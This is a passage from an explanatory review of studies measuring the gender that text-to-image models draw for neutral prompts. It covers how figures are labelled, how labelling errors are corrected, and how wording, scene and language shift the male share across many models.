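
The original model's 53% looks balanced only because strong skews in opposite directions cancel out across the job prompts. The debiased model's 49% reflects a real improvement on prompts of that type, but the skew returned with less familiar prompts. Small additions to a prompt could have a large effect. In the original model, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

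The program chose prompts for their skew, so the 91% does not estimate the model's default. When it searched for prompts that produced women instead, it reached 66% women with the same model. The result shows that strongly skewed prompts exist, but not how common they are. Some of the prompts also weren't gender-neutral. In the search that reached 91%, 17% of the prompts revealed gender and had to be removed, and one of the paper's printed examples describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being".

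On newer models, the simpler method of asking a language model to hint at men worked better than the best automated search. It reached 81% compared with 68% on Flux, and 79% compared with 71% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers were limited to one noise sample per estimate for these models, which may have weakened the search. Still, an auditor looking for male skews in a recent model could reasonably start by asking a language model for suggestions.

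### Changing the scene around a role

Kolli and colleagues tested whether models depict a role the same way when the scene changes. They chose 92 roles, mostly occupations, and wrote three types of prompt for each: one with no scene ("a photo of a doctor"), one with a scene that suits the role, such as a clinic, and one with an unrelated scene, such as a supermarket. With rewordings and alternative scenes, each role had 18 prompts. Four models each generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 66,240. GPT-5-mini then labelled 30 features, including perceived gender, clothing and camera angle.

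In the paper's main examples, dancers were women in 98% to 100% of images and mechanics were men in 94% to 100%, depending on the model. The type of scene changed these shares by at most 8 percentage points. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate stable associations, so gender may be less fixed for many of the other roles. Girrbach and colleagues found that the activity made a large difference to the gender of "a person", but for some roles the job title seems to matter more than the scene.

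The study's consistency score is harder to interpret than these percentages. It divides a label's overall share by one plus the range of that share across the three types of scene, with both in percentage points. A model that drew a woman in all 180 images of a role would score 100. If one of those images showed a man instead, the score would fall to about 37, assuming 60 images for each type of scene.

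Kolli and colleagues also measured entropy-based concentration, averaged over the labelled features. When they pooled all roles, concentration rose from 0.452 without a scene to 0.499 in unrelated scenes, but when they calculated it for each role and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

Adding an unrelated scene to a prompt can lower the average gender concentration within roles while raising it across the pooled images. Suppose a model draws every carpenter as a man and every dancer as a woman. Each role has a concentration of 1, but the pooled images are half men and half women, so their concentration is 0. Now suppose the added scene turns half of the dancers into men. The average for the two roles falls to 0.5, while the pooled images become 75% men, a concentration of 0.19.

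Kolli and colleagues interpret their results similarly, concluding that unrelated scenes pull different roles towards a shared default. That default need not be a man, because the score has no direction and the average covers features as varied as weather and clothing.

### From a count to a claim

Even a precise male share does not identify its cause. The training data, prompt editing and later adjustments by the developer could each lead to 70% men. To separate them, a researcher has to change one and hold the others constant, as Urman and colleagues did with edited prompts. Intent is even harder to establish, because the images could look the same whether a company chose a skew, overlooked it or created it while correcting an earlier one. Balestri therefore draws no conclusions about the developers' intent.

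Repeated prompts can reveal a default, but showing that it is harmful takes a separate argument. Kolli and colleagues point out that a high concentration may reflect how an occupation really looks as much as an unwanted stereotype. Wu and colleagues suggest that an association between women and dresses may be harmless, whereas one between women and kitchens may not be. Their method detects both associations, and people then have to judge whether each is harmful.

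A probe also differs from everyday use, in which people add details, reject pictures and try again. Park and colleagues compared four levels of prompt complexity, from a plain job title to a long description, and found that demographic skew grew with complexity. Their score combined gender with age, ethnicity and appearance, so gender skew on its own may not have grown.

To estimate the share of men in the images users see, a researcher would have to weight each prompt's male share by how often people type that prompt. Companies can record how often people type each one, but outside researchers generally don't have the data. Different weights can produce very different estimates. If nine in ten requests to GPT Image 1.5 were for "someone" and the rest for "a human being", the estimate from Balestri's figures would be about 35% men. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 92%.

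## How is gender read from the images, and how can that go wrong?

To calculate the share of male figures, researchers need a person or a program to label each figure as male or female. When figures are easy to read, the choice between the two can matter little. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, tested their labelling program against human labels and found it almost perfectly accurate. Programs do worse on obscured or unusual figures, and many mislabel women more often than they mislabel men, which can look like a male default in the image generator.

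### People, face software and vision-language models

Human coders see the whole picture, including hair, build, clothes and setting. Vandewiele and colleagues planned to settle doubtful cases, such as staff in surgical masks and caps, by their own majority vote, but they agreed on every one. Coders may agree because they share an assumption about who works as a surgeon, even when the picture doesn't contain enough evidence.

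People also default to male when they label figures. Brielmann, Gaetano and Stolarova (2015), in *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, showed 228 students drawings of adults with short hair, loose clothes and no obvious gender cues. The students called most of the figures male and chose "I don't know" only 6% to 8% of the time. When the same adult appeared next to a child, the gap between male and female answers shrank by 32 percentage points. *Converging Evidence of Ubiquitous Male Bias in Human Sex Perception* reports a male bias for silhouettes of hands and faces too, which tended to be stronger when viewers had only an eighth of a second to look. Coders who hurry through thousands of images may therefore be more prone to this bias.

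Face-analysis software, such as FairFace and DeepFace, finds a face and passes it to a classifier trained on photographs of real people. The software ignores most of the background and, if set to require a face, should return no label for a figure seen from behind. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used DeepFace on 8,000 Stable Diffusion images with the face requirement switched off. They report a face in every image, but with this setting DeepFace returns a label even when it finds no face.

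Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can label the gender of a figure in an image. CLIP measures how well the image matches "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and the better match becomes the label. Other models, such as BLIP-2 and InternVL, generate a text answer to a question about the image. The background can influence these models, so Girrbach and colleagues cropped each figure out of its picture before using InternVL to label it "female", "male" or "unclear/cannot tell". Cropping removes a background such as a garage, but clothing such as overalls remains and may still influence the label.

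### Checking the labels

Researchers usually check a program by comparing its labels with a person's on a sample of images. Raw agreement can mislead when almost all the figures are men. In a set that is 95% male, a program that always answered "man" would agree with an accurate coder 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

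*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so perfect agreement scores 1 and a program that always answers "man" scores 0. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared an AI judge with a human rater on 140 images. They agreed on 135 (96.4%), for a kappa of 0.92. They typically disagreed about ambiguous figures, such as those with an obscured face, where the human was more likely to guess.

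In one much smaller check, a reviewer compared DeepFace's labels with 50 of Gupta and Brown's images and agreed with 48. The 95% confidence interval for that agreement rate is about 87% to 99%, and the total doesn't show whether the two disagreements involved men or women. Even a large check can miss errors that both the reviewers and the software make.

### How far seven programs departed from human labels

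Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, compared seven labelling programs with human coders. They wrote 100 gender-neutral prompts about jobs, personalities, activities, objects and places, and generated 6,000 images, 20 per prompt from each of three models. Two annotators labelled the images independently, with a kappa of 0.86, and then discussed their disagreements. They could not assign a gender to 12.5% of the images, mostly because these showed nobody, several people or no visible face. They labelled about 73% of the rest as male.

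The table shows how accurately each program labelled the clear images it kept, and how well it separated clear images from unclear ones. CLIP-Prob and CLIP-Uncertain are versions of CLIP designed to drop doubtful cases.

| Program | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Clear images kept | Unclear images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 100% | 0% |
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7% | 94.3% | 19.1% | 98.1% |
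| CLIP-Uncertain | 96.5% | 37.4% | 66.2% | 45.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8% | 88.3% | 63.7% | 38.3% |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 97.9% | 71.2% |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 98.9% | 15.0% |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 98.4% | 71.6% |

Every program misread women more often than it misread men. At these error rates, a set of clear images with equal numbers of men and women would appear 54% male with CLIP, 55% with FairFace and 61% with Face++.

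Lyu and colleagues calculate bias as the gap between the numbers of men and women, divided by their total and averaged over prompts. This score doesn't show which gender is overrepresented, so the study's best-known result, that some programs overestimate bias by up to 27%, does not mean that they overcount men by 27%. CLIP-Prob gave the model Dreamlike a score of 0.801 instead of 0.631, which made the least skewed of the three models look like the second most skewed. CLIP-Prob had discarded 81% of the clear images across the study, leaving only three or four per prompt, and such small batches inflate the score.

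CLIP underestimated the bias score for all three models, by 4% to 9%, although it mislabels more women than men. If a prompt for nurses produces 20 women and CLIP labels two of them as men, the score falls from 1 to 0.8, so the error raises the count of men but makes the model look less biased.

Lyu and colleagues then built their own program, which removes images without one clear main face, crops out the figure and labels it with CLIP. Its scores came within about 1% of the human-based ones. They designed it after studying mistakes on these same 6,000 images, so it may do less well on others.

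### Figures with no visible gender

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied the kind of figure that Lyu and colleagues set aside. They used Google's Gemini to generate 60 images of faceless or obscured workers for each of 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. They then prompted four vision-language models with downloadable weights: two versions of Qwen, plus LLaVA and InternVL.

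When the researchers asked what the person was doing, the Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, and described 80% of the delivery drivers as male. The researchers also asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" Most of the answers were "male", even for jobs that women mostly do in the United States. Depending on the model, the male share was 88% to 97% for hairdressers, 72% to 97% for babysitters, 52% to 78% for librarians and 33% to 58% for nurses. Makeup artists were the only group for which most answers were "female" with all four models. Occupational stereotypes alone would have led to mostly "female" answers for hairdressers and babysitters.

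To see where the answers came from, the researchers compared the models' internal activity with gendered words such as "mother" and "husband". For florists, hairdressers and several other occupations, the activity was more closely associated with female words partway through the network, but this association faded before the model answered. Clothing colour also affected the results. In one of the Qwen models, the female association for nurses was more than twice as strong with pink scrubs as with blue ones.

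The generated images might contain faint cues, such as build or posture, that the annotator missed. Real photographs gave similar results, but that check covered only construction workers and medical staff, with ten images per condition. The four models are also fairly small, so larger ones may behave differently.

A labelling model with its own male default can overstate the male default of the image model it is used to measure. Suppose 100 images show 40 recognisable men, 40 recognisable women and 20 faceless figures. Men make up 50% of the recognisable figures. If the labelling model must assign every figure a gender and labels 18 of the faceless ones male, the reported male share rises to 58%.

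Allowing "unclear" as an answer reduces this risk. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* went further and told its labelling models to answer only if they were sure and the image contained visual cues about gender. It also used images on which several models agreed. But agreement gives little protection against a default that the models share, and all four models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested leaned the same way.

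### Correcting the count

A researcher who knows how often a labeller makes each kind of mistake can correct the male share without correcting any individual label. Let *t* be the true male share, *h* the proportion of male-presenting figures that the labeller calls male, and *e* the proportion of female-presenting figures that it calls male. The observed male share *s* is

*s* = *ht* + *e*(1 − *t*)

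Suppose the true share is 50%, and the labeller calls 98% of male-presenting figures and 10% of female-presenting figures male. The observed share is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.54, so a balanced model appears to draw 54% men. Solving the equation for *t* recovers the true share:

*t* = (*s* − *e*) / (*h* − *e*) = (0.54 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) = 0.50

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models used as judges. The size of the error depends on the true share of men. With the labeller in this example, a true share of 5% would be measured as 14%, but 95% would be measured as 94%, so the results would be most distorted for a model that draws mainly women.

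*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tested this kind of correction against hand-labelled images. By the hand labels, 64.2% of one face generator's images showed women. With a classifier that was about 97% accurate, the estimate was 61.0%, and the correction raised it to 63.8%.

The formula can also show which findings labelling errors could overturn. Gupta and Brown argue that such errors could not plausibly explain their overall male share of 76%. If DeepFace made errors at the rates Lyu and colleagues found for Face++, the corrected share would still be 71%. But Gupta and Brown also report 58% men for traditionally female jobs, and the same correction would reduce that to 46%, so men would no longer be the majority.

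### Why the error rates must come from similar images

The correction works only if the rates *h* and *e* are accurate for the images being audited. Teo and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy on celebrity photographs, where it recognised 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. On Lyu and colleagues' generated images, CLIP misread almost 10% of women. Applying the rates from the celebrity photographs to the example above would change 54% to 55%, further from the true 50%. Those rates worked well for Teo and colleagues' generated images, which were also pictures of faces.

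Error rates can change with one word in the prompt. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) ran three face-analysis programs on 26,400 generated faces. The programs misread women's faces substantially more often than men's, particularly when the prompt included a negative attribute such as "unhappy" or "untrustworthy". The researchers treated the gender in the prompt as the correct answer, so people might also have read some of the misclassified women's faces as male. Still, using a single average error rate would correct too much for women with positive attributes and too little for women with negative ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where error rates from a convenient sample can give the wrong correction when some items are harder to label than others.

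The corrected figure is sometimes impossible. One of the models Balestri tested drew men in 6% of images, and correcting that with *h* = 98% and *e* = 10% gives about −5%, so those rates cannot be right for those images.

The researcher also needs enough hand-labelled images. If the 10% error rate came from five mistakes on 50 women, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 21%, and the corrected share in the example could be anywhere from 43% to 53%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when a labeller separates the two classes poorly. With CLIP-Uncertain, *h* − *e* is only 0.34, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of about three points in the corrected share. The safest approach is to hand-label a random sample from each group of prompts in the audit and calculate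 each group's error rates separately.

### What filtering removes

The formula does not work for faceless figures, because they have no perceived gender to recover. Researchers usually discard them, so the male share covers only figures whose gender someone could read. In Lyu and colleagues' study, Stable Diffusion XL produced 68.8% men, 12.9% women and 18.3% unclear images. The male share is 84% when the unclear images are discarded, but only 69% of all the images show recognisable men. Reporting all three percentages would let readers see both shares.

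Filtering can also change the mix of prompts. Girrbach and colleagues kept 2.3 million of their 3.2 million images and dropped a prompt for a given model if fewer than 100 of its 200 images remained. For Flux, 574 of 575 job prompts remained, but 395 of 500 object prompts and 1,149 of 1,405 activity prompts did. An average over the remaining prompts therefore gives jobs more weight than an average over the original list would.

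Girrbach and colleagues also removed images that showed both men and women. Suppose a model produces 40 images of a man alone, 20 of a woman alone and 40 of one man and one woman together. Men make up 57% of the people in these images, but 67% after the mixed images are removed.

Some researchers replace unclear images instead, which keeps the total the same and makes the loss harder to notice. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) describes regenerating every image that an annotator marked "unsure" or that the annotators disagreed about, until all of them agreed, so the final set contains no ambiguous figures. This could also shift the male share. If annotators hesitate more over women with short hair and work clothes than over men dressed the same way, the procedure will remove more of those women.

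An "unclear" label can also cover both figures that show too little to judge gender, such as a firefighter in a mask, and androgynous people whose faces are fully visible but may fit neither "male" nor "female". Lyu and colleagues' annotators had a separate category for cases such as nonbinary gender, but the programs could only answer "male" or "female" or drop the image. If an image generator began to draw more androgynous people, a program with two labels would divide them between men and women, and a program with an "unclear" label might group them with the masked figures, so the change would not be visible in either program's results.

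## What do image generators draw when gender is left open?

Early evidence suggested that image generators default to men. In 2023, Ghosh and Caliskan prompted Stable Diffusion for "a person" without specifying gender or nationality. According to Balestri's summary, the images most resembled light-skinned Western men and least resembled nonbinary or non-Western people. The finding is about resemblance, so it doesn't show what share of the images depicted men. Weinmann and colleagues also expected image generators to draw more men than women and preregistered that prediction, but 73% of their 2025 portraits of "a person" showed women.

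In newer counts, the share of men in images from bare prompts ranges from under 1% to over 99%. It depends on the model, its version, the exact wording and sometimes the language of the prompt.

### Two commercial models, two defaults

Balestri tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, as available on 28 January 2026. Four bare prompts, each run 400 times on each model, produced 3,200 photorealistic images. DeepFace detected a face in every image and labelled it as a man or a woman. The table shows the share of faces labelled as men for each prompt, with both models combined in the last column.

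| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 56.4% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 51.1% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 32.4% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| All four prompts | 70.6% | 6.3% | 38.5% |

The 38.5% figure combines results from two models with opposite defaults. The combined result for "an individual" is even more misleading. One model drew 92% men and the other 90% women, so the total is almost evenly split, although neither model gives users an even chance of a man or a woman.

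Changing the wording shifted GPT Image 1.5's results by many more percentage points than Gemini's, and Balestri concludes that wording matters a great deal for the first model and very little for the second. But Gemini's odds of drawing a man were about 31 times as high for "a human being" (54 men) as for "someone" (2 men). Ranking the four prompts by how often they produced men also gives the same order for both models, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The models may associate these phrases with gender in similar ways, even though one defaults to men and the other to women. Similarly, Girrbach and colleagues found that in the five open models they tested, prompts that began with "an individual" gave slightly more men than average, and prompts that began with "a person" gave slightly more women.

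Labelling errors can't explain the gap between the two models. Even if DeepFace labelled 98% of the men and 10% of the women as male, the corrected share of men for GPT Image 1.5 would be 69%.

The models differed much less in the apparent race and age of their figures. DeepFace classified 96% of Gemini's figures and 97% of GPT's as white, and estimated their average ages as 26.5 and 31.7. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier skew toward men, but the images alone cannot confirm that.

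### "A person" in thirteen models

Two other studies used portrait prompts with the word "person" and no role or trait. Weinmann and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 through Microsoft Bing, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1. They generated half of the images in early March 2025 and the other half four weeks later, in case a temporary change affected the results. One researcher labelled the figures by hand, and a second independently labelled a fifth of them and agreed every time.

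Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested eight downloadable models released between 2023 and 2025, four by Western developers and four by Chinese ones. Their prompt was "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing." They collected 1,000 faces from each model and labelled them with FairFace. Together with Balestri's results for "a person", this gives male shares for thirteen models:

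| Model | Male share | Images | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus V0.3 | 97.0% | 1,000 | Wei and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image, with an add-on for facial detail | 87.3% | 1,000 | Wei and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 82.8% | 1,000 | Wei and colleagues |
| Flux-Schnell | 64.0% | 1,000 | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 63.7% | 400 | Balestri |
| Kolors | 53.8% | 1,000 | Wei and colleagues |
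| Wan2.1 | 52.8% | 1,000 | Wei and colleagues |
| DALL·E 3 | 51.6% | 64 | Weinmann and colleagues |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 17.8% | 1,000 | Wei and colleagues |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 15.6% | 64 | Weinmann and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 12.5% | 64 | Weinmann and colleagues |
| SANA 1.5 | 4.9% | 1,000 | Wei and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 1.0% | 400 | Balestri |

Five models drew clearly more men, five drew clearly more women, and three came within four percentage points of an even split. Of those three, DALL·E 3 has the least certain estimate, because it is based on 64 images and has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 63%. The thirteen shares average 47%, but most of the models are far from that figure.

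The prompts differed between studies, so small differences in the table may not mean much. Weinmann and colleagues began every prompt with "color portrait photograph of a" and acknowledge that models might associate colourful portraits with women. But Wei and colleagues used a single prompt, and their results still range from 5% to 97% men.

A model's country of origin explains little of this variation. The Western models in Wei and colleagues' study averaged 62% men and the Chinese models 53%, but Proteus and SANA, both Western, differ by 92 percentage points. Models in the same product family can also differ. Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, both made by Stability AI, have opposite defaults in the table, so a 2023 finding about "Stable Diffusion" may not apply to a later version.

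### Adding a word

A model that draws mostly women for "a person" may draw mostly men after a small addition to the prompt. Weinmann and colleagues generated 576 images for three prompts, with 64 images per prompt on each platform. These are the male shares:

| Platform | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 51.6% | 54.7% | 71.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 12.5% | 18.8% | 100% |
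| Midjourney 6.1 | 15.6% | 12.5% | 57.8% |
| All three | 26.6% | 28.6% | 76.6% |

Adding "competent" to the prompt raised the male share on every platform, by 20 percentage points for DALL·E 3, 42 for Midjourney and 88 for Stable Diffusion XL. Across the three platforms, it made the odds of a man nine times as high. Stable Diffusion XL drew no women in 64 attempts with "competent", though its true share of women could plausibly be as high as about 6%. It had drawn mostly women for "person" alone, so testing only that prompt would have suggested the opposite result.

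The lack of an effect from "warm" is harder to interpret because two of the platforms already drew more than 80% women for "person", which left little room for an increase. Weinmann and colleagues also note that "warm" could produce images related to temperature, such as someone in a woolly hat, and suggest trying "friendly" or "trustworthy" instead.

Wei and colleagues added emotions to their portrait prompt. Without an emotion, the eight models they tested drew men 58% of the time on average. The share rose to 73% for "fearful", 74% for "sad" and 80% for "surprised", and "angry" caused the largest shift. People tend to associate anger with men but sadness and fear more with women, so the models did not simply reproduce human stereotypes. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models link negative emotions in general with men.

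The angry figures were also older. The share of faces that FairFace classified as aged 20 to 39 fell from 80% to 40%, so "angry" changed the kind of person drawn as well as the expression.

FairFace might have misclassified frowning women as men, so Wei and colleagues tested it on images from prompts that specified gender. It correctly classified at least 97% of both men and women for every emotion. Covered faces may also have skewed the results, and this is harder to rule out. Several models often drew fearful people with their hands over their faces, and the researchers replaced any image in which the software found no face. If women covered their faces more often than men, the remaining images would contain too many men.

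Naming a role in the prompt can also shift the result. In the University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body images*, Delaney Thibodeau and colleagues describe 300 images from Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. When the prompt asked for an athlete without specifying sex, 90% of the images showed a male body. This figure covers only some of the 300 images, since others came from different prompts. The university does not give the model versions, so the result is difficult to compare with others.

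"Athlete" covers many sports, and the share of men in generated images varies widely among them. Girrbach and colleagues found 98% men for football activities and 17% for a group of activities centred on yoga. A request for "an athlete" leaves the sport open as well as the gender, so a model that usually drew football or baseball players would draw mostly men even if it drew women for yoga.

### Activities, places and objects

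Girrbach and colleagues left gender open in a wider range of situations. They tested Flux, Flux-Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, which they considered the strongest open models at the time. Their 3,217 prompts produced about 2.3 million usable images. They grouped similar prompts, such as "doing grocery shopping" and "shopping at walmart", and averaged the shares within each group.

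The gender the models drew varied with the activity. Men made up 15% of the people doing crafts, 17% of those shopping, 19% of those caring for pets and 24% of those baking. They made up 97% of the people mowing lawns, 92% of those maintaining cars and 91% of those playing computer games. In a separate analysis of household chores, the male share was 32% for laundry and 34% for washing dishes, but 95% for outdoor work on the house. Men were also the majority in paid work, at 66% for ordinary work activities and 76% for moneymaking activities. Teaching and writing were exceptions, at 37% and 41%.

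Some results are hard to explain through stereotypes alone. The models drew men in 90% of images of people watching films and 87% of those of people watching television. Girrbach and colleagues cite research in which young men spent more time watching television and video than young women, but that difference seems too small to explain nine men in ten. The models also drew more women with flutes and violins than with drums or guitars, which matches the instruments' gender associations, yet men still appeared in 73% of images across all instruments. A general tendency to draw men, strengthened or weakened by each instrument's associations, would produce this result.

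Settings leaned much further towards men. Schools (32%), childcare places (40%), and shops and student accommodation (45% each) had the lowest male shares. Shops varied widely. Of the 14 types where at least one model drew 60% or more women, 9 related to fashion, beauty or luxury, including perfume shops and fitting rooms. At the other extreme, men made up about 90% of the people in shipping locations, 91% in industrial workplaces and 93% at baseball grounds. Most office settings were also mostly male, although receptions and call centres had comparatively high shares of women.

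Activities and settings may produce different results because a place gives less information about the person in it. "A person who is crocheting" describes what someone does, whereas "a person in the parking lot" mainly describes the background, so the model may draw something closer to its default person. Wei and colleagues tested two of the same models with a bare portrait prompt and found male shares of 64% for Flux-Schnell and 83% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so at least those two have a male default even without a setting. Parking lots and factories also have masculine associations, so both explanations may be partly true.

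The five models were largely similar in which prompts produced more women and which produced more men, especially for activities and occupations. Because the models come from only two developers, this similarity is weaker evidence of a general pattern than it would be among five unrelated models. Larger models were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones. A few prompts accidentally revealed a gender. For example, activity prompts that mentioned a son produced 98% men.

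### The language of the prompt

Translating a prompt can change the result even if the meaning stays the same. Kolors drew men 54% of the time with the English portrait prompt. When Wei and colleagues used a Chinese prompt with no gender markers, it drew men 99.7% of the time. The other three Chinese models showed no such change. Grammatical gender cannot explain the change in Kolors, because neither prompt had any.

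*Beyond Content* isolates the effect of grammar by using nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the gender people associate with them. The French "une sentinelle" (a guard) is grammatically feminine, although people tend to imagine guards as men. The German "der Wildfang" is masculine but means a tomboy. The researchers chose 40 such nouns in each of five languages: French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. They also translated each noun into English and Chinese for comparison. In April 2025, they generated 28,800 images from these prompts with DALL·E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux Pro 1.1.

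Masculine grammar had a large effect. For the masculine nouns, the average male share rose from 22% in English to 73% in the original language, and it rose for every combination of language and model. These nouns have feminine associations, so the 22% is not typical of English prompts. Other words in the prompts, such as "un seul" and "engagé" in French, also had to agree with the noun, so each model received several signs of masculine gender.

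Feminine grammar had a much smaller average effect. The share of women in the results averages about 35% in English and 38% in the original languages, and the results section also gives the average change as 3 points. The paper's abstract instead reports an increase from 28% to 38%. The 3-point average combines increases and decreases. Feminine French nouns raised the share of women drawn by Flux from 15% to 53%, whereas feminine German nouns lowered the share drawn by DALL·E 3 from 53% to 25%.

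Feminine nouns raised the share of women by 18 points when compared with Chinese instead of English. The researchers suspect that developers have worked harder to reduce male skews for English prompts, which would leave less room for feminine grammar to make a difference, but they acknowledge that their data cannot prove this.

Researchers at TU Darmstadt, the Technical University of Munich and other institutions reached an apparently different conclusion in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*. They tested five multilingual models (MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4-6B and Lumina 2) in nine languages, generating 100 images for each of 3,630 prompts. They found strong gender skews in every language but no clear link to grammatical gender. For example, MultiFusion was much more skewed in Spanish than in French, although both mark gender on nouns.

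Both findings can be correct because the multilingual study measures how far the results are from an even gender split, but not in which direction. Suppose a model draws 20% men for a job in English and 80% in German. The masculine German noun has reversed the majority, but the deviation is 0.30 in both languages. This measure can miss the kind of shift that *Beyond Content* found.

Image generators sometimes follow a gender stereotype even when the prompt uses a masculine noun. The multilingual study used the generic masculine, such as the German "Doktor", which can mean a male doctor or a doctor of unknown gender. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025), these prompts produced mostly white men for jobs such as accountant, but still tended to produce women for caring professions.

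The researchers also tried to avoid gendered job titles by describing the work, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". This reduced the skew on average but left much of it in place. It also produced fewer portraits, because the models often drew a whole scene of someone at work. MultiFusion needed a median of 122 attempts to produce 100 recognisable faces with these descriptions, compared with 109 for job titles. The descriptions still had grammatical gender, since the word for "person" is feminine in German, French, Italian and Spanish.

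German writers sometimes use a "gender star" to include everyone, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer of any gender. In the researchers' examples, adding the star could change the person pictured from a man to a woman, but usually not from a woman to a man. This may be because the software splits "Jurist\*in" into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending, and splits the feminine "Juristin" into the same stem and ending. If the model ignores the unfamiliar star, only the feminine word is left. A writer who wants to leave gender open may therefore get more images of women without intending to.

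Some of the lowest skews in the study came from languages that a model was not officially trained on. The images were close to random and often did not match the prompt, and some of these languages required thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces. An even split between men and women in such a language is weak evidence of fairness, because the model may not have processed the prompt correctly.

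German job titles also gave mixed results in *BAFIS*. Playground v2.5 drew about 70% men from English titles and more than 80% from German ones. Across the models tested, however, most job categories were less skewed in German.

### Audits from the second half of 2026

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since January 2026. *IMPLICIT-Bench*, from September, tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) with 1,831 neutral prompts. A vision-language model rated how stereotyped the images were on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image and 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3.

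GPT Image 2 produced the most stereotyped images, even though 99.6% of them matched the prompt. Better prompt-following does not solve the problem, since a neutral prompt contains no instruction about gender. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions, so its lower stereotype score covers a different set of prompts. The scores also combine gender with other kinds of stereotype, so they do not show whether GPT Image 2 still draws men for "a human being" or whether Nano Banana 2 still draws women.

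*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, from October, includes the same two models and Midjourney v8 and FLUX.2. However, every prompt for its main set of 30,240 images specifies a man or a woman, so those images cannot show which gender the models draw by default.

Writing in September, Gupta and Brown compared an older OpenAI model, GPT-image-1, with four versions of Stable Diffusion. GPT-image-1 drew a smaller share of men in two male-dominated jobs, programmer (80%, compared with at least 97% for the Stable Diffusion models) and firefighter (70%, compared with at least 94%). But all the models drew only men as construction workers, and men made up 35% of GPT-image-1's nurses, similar to the other models' 35% to 42%. GPT-image-1 was tested on just 20 images per job, so most of its percentages could be off by about 20 points.

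### What is stable and what reverses

Results are least stable when the prompt asks for a person without further description. The more common gender can reverse between companies, between models from the same company, and even within one model, as it did in GPT Image 1.5 between "a person" and "someone". Strong gender associations are more consistent. Construction workers were men in every model that Gupta and Brown tested, and the word "competent" increased the male share on all three of Weinmann and colleagues' platforms, regardless of the share each started from.

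In Weinmann and colleagues' portraits, Stable Diffusion XL drew only 12.5% men for "a person". But Gupta and Brown found that at least 94% of the programmers, firefighters and construction workers it drew were men, and even among nurses at least 40% were men. The prompts and labelling methods differed, but the model appears to have a female default for bare portraits and a strong male skew for some jobs. A test with only one type of prompt would have missed one of these tendencies. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which drew 94% women for bare prompts, could similarly draw mostly men in settings such as a factory or a football stadium.

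Age varied less between models than gender did. In six of the eight models Wei and colleagues tested, more than 80% of the faces generated from neutral prompts were aged 20 to 39. Even models with completely different gender results drew mostly young adults. White faces were also common, but about 90% of Hunyuan-DiT's faces were Asian.

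## Where do the defaults come from, and what happens when developers intervene?

A gender skew can enter an image generator through its training pictures, the text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, the guidance setting, later tuning for image quality, or edits to the prompt. Researchers get causal evidence when they change one of these, hold the rest constant and see the male share of images change. Observing that men are common in both the training data and the output provides only correlational evidence. Most causal evidence comes from models that anyone can download, because experimenters need access to the part they change.

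### Training pictures and their captions

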